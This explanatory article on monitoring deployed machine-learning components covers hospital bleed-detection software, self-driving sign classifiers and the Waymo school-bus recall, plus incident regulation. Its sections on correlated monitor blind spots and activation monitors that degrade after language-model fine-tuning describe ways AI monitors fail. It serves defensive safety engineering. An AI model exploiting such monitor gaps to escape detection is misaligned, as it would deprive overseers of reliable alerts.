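Training data collected in service can also contain the old model's mistakes. If radiologists tend to accept the software's "no bleed" results, their reports will include some of its misses, and a model trained on those reports learns to repeat them. Labelling scans without seeing the software's result, as in the audits, reduces this problem.

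### Carrying the safety case over

The University of York team behind the sign monitor has a procedure, called transfer assurance, for components that need an update because the system or its surroundings have changed. Vardal and colleagues outline three stages with six activities in all. In the first stage, engineers use AMLAS to develop the component, its safety case and its monitors, and put the monitors into service. The later stages deal with changes that make the safety case invalid. Engineers analyse how a change affects the argument, then respond so that the system stays acceptably safe.

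This lets engineers reuse whatever the change has left intact. The table applies the idea to the sign classifier, with illustrative entries.

| Part of the safety case | New camera, same model | Retrained model, same camera and roads | Same car in a new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards and tolerated miss rate | Keep | Keep | Review |
| Evidence that the data represent the roads | Review | Redo | Redo |
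| Test results for the model | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Thresholds of the monitors | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Processing time on the car's computer | Review | Redo | Keep |

The monitor thresholds need new work in every column. For example, the training labels for York's monitor record how accurate the old classifier was at each strength of haze and blur. After retraining, the new classifier may be accurate in haze that used to be rated red, or fail in haze that used to be rated green, so engineers have to measure its accuracy again and train a new monitor.

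The method can also go wrong when engineers decide what to keep. An engineer who marks the hazards "keep" after a camera change has assumed that the camera affects only image quality. If the new camera has a narrower view, the car may detect signs later and need to brake harder. Vardal and colleagues' experiment tests only the monitor from the first stage, so it gives no evidence on how reliably engineers make these decisions.

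### Returning to service with a new baseline

A repaired component should start at amber, or in shadow mode if even a few failures would be serious. A fleet operator can install it in a small share of cars first. The team should decide in advance how many cases it needs to see before returning the component to green, because people who want the problem to be over may accept a first week without problems as enough evidence.

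The hospital also has to restart the control charts. Suppose the repaired bleed software misses three of 100 bleeds a month. The cumulative sum described earlier had an allowance of six, so it would rarely raise an alarm if misses later rose to five. The hospital should therefore lower the allowance to about four, set a new alarm limit and reset the sum to zero. It should also keep the old version's record separate.

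The safety limit must not change when performance declines, because it is based on the hazard and not on the baseline, which describes normal performance. If the safety case allows five missed bleeds in 100 and the software still misses seven after repair, raising the allowance to eight would only stop the alert. A hospital that compared each version with the previous one could go from five misses to seven to nine in this way.

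### Who acts in a hospital

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both traditional and generative AI. The framework is based on a duty to take specific action when a system does not behave as intended. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person should do. The results inform decisions about which systems to update, modify or withdraw.

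The framework has three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What staff check | Example for bleed software | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the system runs without errors, and whether other IT changes have affected it | Some scans never reach the software | IT staff restore the connection, and radiologists read the skipped scans first |
| Performance | Whether it stays accurate as medical practice and its input data change | Missed bleeds rise from 5% to 12% | The clinical lead restricts its use and calls in the vendor |
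| Impact | Whether it still benefits patients and clinicians | Patients with bleeds get treatment no sooner than before | The hospital changes the workflow or withdraws the software |

The impact check tests whether the component is still useful, which error rates don't measure. If the hospital hires enough radiologists to read every scan within ten minutes, software that reorders the queue may bring no benefit, however accurate it is.

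Keyes and colleagues write that such a framework is hard to carry out because monitoring takes effort and money that health systems with limited resources may lack. Monitoring is also hard to fit into a large organisation where departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently. For example, the person assigned to act on a fall in accuracy may face opposition from a department head who values the time the software saves.

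*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, recommends designating one person for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. Staff from radiology, medical physics, IT and other groups share the work. They check whether people use the software as intended, whether it processes all relevant scans promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.

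The College also tells departments to list every AI device with its current version and the year that version was installed. British law has required this since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as CT scans. But the year alone is too imprecise for finding the cause of a problem. If accuracy drops in March, the hospital needs to know the exact day the version changed.

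When performance changes, the hospital contacts the vendor, which may recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model. The College asks staff to report adverse incidents to Britain's medicines and devices regulator themselves rather than leave this to the vendor. These include events that almost caused an injury or could have affected a patient's diagnosis. The College also encourages hospitals to share audit results and provides a register for finding others with the same product. Comparing results helps a hospital tell whether a fault comes from the product or from its own scanners or patients, because a product fault is likely to appear at other hospitals too.

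Few published methods connect all these steps. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that existing tools often handle detection, documentation or governance separately. They rarely link an alert to the model's history, the person responsible and the evidence a regulator needs. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic operation.

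### Rules for changes and incidents

Regulators want manufacturers to repair faulty components, but a repaired model is not exactly the product they approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles this with predetermined change control plans. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again.

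The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they must comply with the law behind it. A plan should describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The method covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. For the bleed detector, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new scanner models if the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds on a separate test set and does no worse for any patient group.

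Such a plan speeds up only the repairs that the manufacturer foresaw. A fault with an unexpected cause may need a change outside the plan, and therefore a new application, so the hospital depends on containment for longer. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

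Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Containment that leaves the model unchanged, such as taking the system out of use, fits this rule better than hurried retraining.

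Article 73, like the monitoring duties of Article 72, has little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. For medical devices, the article will cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because manufacturers already report harm to patients under medical-device law. It does not apply directly to cars.

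### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the fault, which most of its cars receive in mid-September |
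| 22 September | The first event that Waymo later traces to the fault occurs |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
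| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The update had made the older feature activate at the wrong time, which a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed. The fix gave staying stopped priority over moving out of the way.

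Several parties detected the problem separately. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event of 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the federal investigation to a media report that showed a car in Atlanta passing a bus while children were getting off, also on 22 September. That report led the Austin district to search the recordings from its own buses' cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported anything, and the cameras supplied the ground truth that Waymo's cars lacked.

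Containment was weak, as fifty-six days passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, and most cars kept driving with the fault until November. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. One car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Four days after the demand, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service. Waymo responded much faster to the flooded road five months later.

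The November fix did not end the violations. Five of the first 19 came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received them yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time every affected car had the fix.

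It is hard to tell from Austin's figures whether the fix at least made violations rarer. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before its letter and five more in the eight weeks after it. Only about five of those eight weeks were school weeks, and at the old rate, five school weeks would produce five or fewer violations about a quarter of the time. It would take about 20 school weeks without a violation to show by counting alone that the fix had cut the rate by 90%. Waymo began installing the fix six days after deciding to, so its validation must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation or recorded encounters.

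The violations also had more than one cause. In the January violation described earlier, a remote operator gave the car a wrong answer, which the November fix could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers break this rule too, and the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds. But about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, because its cars together meet far more buses than one driver does. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus.

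In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the earlier remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. This confirms that the repair was incomplete but does not show that the incident rate stayed the same, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix.

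Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If Austin kept checking its recordings in the same way, about 20 school weeks without a citation would be strong evidence that later changes worked. But a citation requires a working camera and someone to review the video, and NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents. NHTSA's query could lead to another recall.

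## Testing the monitors and the alert scheme

People stop, repair and restart components in response to alerts, so they also need evidence that the alerts are right. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a perception network failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult driving scenarios without reporting a problem, and a separate monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one failure, glare made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alert because a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area in front of the car. This is a good result, but the sample is small, so at 95% confidence the monitor's true miss rate could still be as high as 19%.

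Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list other ways a safety argument built on a monitor can fail. The monitor may take too long to run its checks, or become outdated as sensors wear, the component learns or the surroundings change. It may also depend on the same satellite signal as the component, or perform poorly in the same situations. Shared weaknesses are the hardest to notice, because there is no alert when the component and the monitor fail together.

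### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But suppose half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as low sun that dazzles both cameras. The common cause then accounts for 5% of dangerous cases. In the remaining 95%, each monitor misses 5 cases in 95 for reasons of its own, so

P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 · (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

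The second monitor cuts the misses by about half, instead of the nine tenths expected if the two monitors failed independently. A third monitor with the same weakness would only bring the miss rate down to 5.0%. A much worse monitor with different weaknesses would help more. If it missed 30% of dangerous cases, independently of the first monitor, the pair would miss 3%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

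P(both miss) = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, which is zero if they are independent. If each monitor misses 10% of cases, both miss 1% plus ρ times 9%, and the low-sun example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47. Gorbett and colleagues tested language models that judged whether statements were true, and found average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28. At 0.28, two monitors with 10% miss rates would both miss 3.5% of cases. Cameras and lidar will have different correlations from those language models, so a carmaker has to measure its own.

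Choosing a different kind of model has limited benefit. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal signals, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. For driving, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) warns that engineers can't assume that perception networks are independent, even if they use different sources of data.

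A monitor that reads the component's own internal signals can't detect a failure when those signals look normal. For example, if the network turns an image of a pedestrian in a dark coat into the same internal values as an empty road, the monitor accepts those values. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore adds a separately trained general-purpose model to catch people the detector misses in this way.

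A team can test whether two monitors fail independently if their miss rates are fairly high. In 300 staged dangerous cases, two independent monitors with 10% miss rates would both miss about three, while the monitors in the low-sun example would both miss about 16. Such a test is impossible at very low miss rates. If each monitor misses one case in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of one in 100 million, but showing that rate would take about 300 million dangerous cases without a joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call multiplying the rates simplistic, because some situations are hard for every perception system and testers keep finding new ones however many they collect. They accept diversity as one layer of protection but want a conventionally engineered backup behind it.

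### A safer driver with a less effective monitor

A monitor can also become less effective without changing itself. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens when a driving network is trained further. In a driving simulator, they trained a network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands, and saved five versions during training. The monitor, which used lidar and no machine learning, braked when the car came too close to an obstacle to stop safely.

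The researchers ran every version through 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed the same trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the last.

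| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 | Version 5 | Crashes the monitor prevented, version 2 | Version 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

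Version 5 drove best without the monitor, but with the monitor on, the car was safest with version 2 at every traffic level. In default traffic, the extra training reduced crashes by 0.21 per kilometre, but the monitor also prevented about that many fewer, because the network had mostly learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

An engineer who tests the monitor on one version and reuses the result for another will underestimate the crash rate. Averaged over the four traffic levels, version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Combining version 5's crash rate without the monitor with the monitor's success rate on version 2 gives an estimate of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

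The study's numbers do not apply to real cars. Even version 5 crashed every two or three kilometres without the monitor, and the setup did not allow false alarms to cause crashes. The study covers one training run and gives no error margins, so the small difference in default traffic could be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result is still enough to rule out a safety case that simply assumes the monitor works equally well on every new version. It also gives good reason to share the worry of one practitioner interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), who complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor".

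Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a well-trained driving network. In the nearest later work, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated language models but left the monitors of their internal signals unchanged. Each monitor received a ranking score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, the score fell by at least 0.05 in only 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, a form of further training, it fell by at least that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and about one monitor in seven became unusable.

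Duan could repair the outdated monitors without new labels, by mapping the updated model's signals back to their old positions. This would not have helped the simulated car, because its monitor never used the network's signals and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent.

The vehicle can also change. A safety shield is software that replaces a learned controller's unsafe commands, and its calculations depend on assumptions about the machine. If worn brakes deliver 25% less force, the braking distance grows by a third. In simulations by Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, 2026), a shield with outdated assumptions allowed collisions until an update corrected its assumptions.

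A monitor that keeps learning in service can perform worse than a fixed one until conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares fixed and continuously updated monitors that predict robot failures. Before conditions changed, the updated monitor ranked failures less well than the fixed one, scoring 0.56 against 0.62, because a handful of new outcomes added more noise than information. It did better than the fixed monitor only after a change. A monitor that updates itself also needs retesting, because earlier test results apply to an earlier version.

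### A test programme

Injecting faults means breaking something on purpose and checking that the right response follows. A team can freeze the camera image, delay messages, delete a pedestrian from the detector's output or switch off the monitor itself. It should trace each fault through to the final response, checking that the car slows down or that someone answers the hospital's phone, including at night.

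Some injected faults let the team find errors that two monitors both miss, even without ground truth. For example, the team can give both monitors the same sign image twice, once with the output "30" and once with "50". At least one output must be wrong, so if both monitors accept both outputs, they have missed the same error. Gorbett and colleagues ran this kind of test with pairs of contradictory statements. It exposed between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and the method, so passing it is only weak evidence that the monitors don't miss the same errors.

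For fog, dirt and blur, the team increases the disturbance in small steps and notes when the component's error rate passes the tolerated limit and when the alert level changes. The alert level should change before the error rate passes the limit. Some of the disturbances should be new to the monitor's developers, because a monitor can detect one kind well and miss another, as the runway monitors did with frosted blur. At each step, the team needs to measure both the safety gained and the availability lost.

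Past incidents make good tests because they don't depend on anyone imagining what could go wrong. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. In a replay of this case, a monitor that only checks whether the sensors have detected something would raise no alert, but one that reacts to the third change of classification would raise an alert at least 2.7 seconds before the impact. The team should keep some incidents secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune a monitor to catch every case on the list.

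A replay can show that an alert would have come, but not that braking would have prevented the crash, because the recorded world doesn't react. To test whether braking would have worked, the team needs a simulation like the one Terrosi and colleagues used, or a test track.

Audits of outputs marked green show how many errors the monitor misses in real use. Suppose a component produces 10,000 outputs in a month, and the monitor marks 9,000 of them green. People check all 1,000 amber and red outputs and find 90 errors. They also check a random sample of 450 green outputs and find two errors, which suggests about 40 among all 9,000. The monitor has missed about 40 of 130 errors, or 31%.

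However, two errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The true number of errors among the green outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 144, which would put the monitor's miss rate between 5% and 62%. The team should combine several months of audits before it puts a figure in the safety case.

The team also has to measure the timing of each alert. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) measures the time between a monitor's first warning and the hazard itself, in tests that include an artificial pancreas. This is more useful than the delay since the problem began, because it can be compared directly with the time the response needs. Averages are misleading here. For example, warnings might average four seconds for a car that needs three seconds to slow down, but one in ten might come less than a second before the hazard. The team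 should report the share of hazards with enough warning, counting hazards without any alert as failures.

The team should retest the monitor after every change to the component. Duan recommends retesting by default after fine-tuning, and quick spot checks after quantization. The old test cases are not enough because they contain the old version's failures. If the new version no longer fails in these ways, the team has to find the failures that remain and test the monitor on them. The team should also examine the monitor's results from the first days after the change separately. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* does this because a total over the whole period can hide a burst of false alarms at the start.

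### What colours hide

Sorting monitor scores into three colours loses information, even if the monitors are perfect. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, makes this objection formally for risk matrices, which are coloured grids that rate each hazard by how likely and how severe it is. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same colour to risks of very different sizes and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

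A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In an invented example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the risk is their product, and the grid divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard that scores 0.45 on both scales has a risk of 0.20 and falls in the green cell. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.05 falls in an amber cell, although its risk is 0.03. Cox also showed that if severe hazards tend to be rare, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

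A scheme based on one measured quantity cannot put components in the wrong order on that quantity. If red starts at a 20% miss rate, every red component misses more than every amber one. But the scheme does this by ignoring severity. A car that misreads 25% of signs at 130 km/h may be more dangerous than one that misreads 35% at 30 km/h, although only the slower car is at amber in the York scheme. The thresholds therefore have to depend on speed, or on whatever else determines the harm. The order can also be wrong when managers compare the colours of different systems, since red on a display may matter less than amber on a brake.

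Cox's point about the poor resolution of risk matrices applies fully to colour levels. If amber runs from a 5% to a 20% miss rate, it covers components whose miss rates differ by up to a factor of four. A manager who divides a repair budget by colour would treat them alike, and Cox objects to using matrices to allocate resources for the same reason. Showing the measured value and its trend next to the colour addresses this. The response can also become stronger within amber, as it does for banks under the Basel rules.

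The thresholds between colours are also arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, a component with a miss rate of 4.9% is green and one with a miss rate of 5.1% is amber, although they are practically the same. Hysteresis and gradual responses reduce this effect, but a decision such as switching off a hospital's software still needs a cut-off. Calculating the cut-off from the tolerated harm at least gives a reason for where it is set.

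### Moving thresholds and permanent amber

A single measured threshold is easy to change, and organisations have reasons to change it. Each alert takes time to handle, and where dangerous conditions are rare, most red alerts may be false. Staff with alarm fatigue will welcome a higher threshold, and so will a manager whose bonus depends on the share of time at green.

A higher alert threshold is sometimes justified. To check, the team can rerun last year's data with the old and new thresholds and list the alerts that disappear. If 40 of 60 alerts disappear and six of those 40 pointed to real errors, someone outside the team has to decide, in writing, whether missing those six is acceptable. Lowering a threshold to improve safety can be quicker, but the team still has to check that the extra alerts don't overwhelm the people who answer them.

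Amber can also last so long that people stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Staff at a hospital whose software has been at amber for months without a known injury can easily reason the same way.

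A time limit on amber can prevent this, and the safety case can supply the number. Suppose dangerous errors are five times as frequent at amber as at green, even with the amber restrictions, and the safety case tolerates an average of 1.5 times the green rate. If a is the share of time at amber, then

(1 − a) · 1 + a · 5 = 1.5

so a is 12.5%, or about 45 days a year. Permanent amber would exceed the tolerated rate by a factor of more than three. Once the 45 days have passed, the component should go to red unless a named person outside the team extends the limit on the basis of new evidence. Extensions can become routine too, so the organisation should report how many it has granted.

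### Why keep the colours

The main argument for a traffic-light scheme is that people agree on the responses before anyone is under pressure. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's managers had to decide while the backlog was growing. A fixed response also protects the person who acts. A duty consultant who switches off the software at night is following a rule the hospital has already approved, and does not have to prove that the software is faulty.

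Colours are also quick to read, which matters for a pilot or a nurse watching several displays. This speed does not help software, which can compare a number with a limit just as fast.

The amber level has a precedent in nuclear power. Bloomfield and Rushby describe plants with a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. An amber response can likewise make a car's emergency stops rarer. The plant's safety, however, depends on the shutdown system, which engineers have to assure as if the limitation system might fail.

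These replies support fixed limits and agreed responses more than they support the colours. A display that showed the miss rate with two marked limits, used with the same rules, would have the same advantages but be slower to read. Showing the number beside the colour takes almost no effort, and it lets an engineer notice when a component's miss rate has risen from 6% to 19% within amber.
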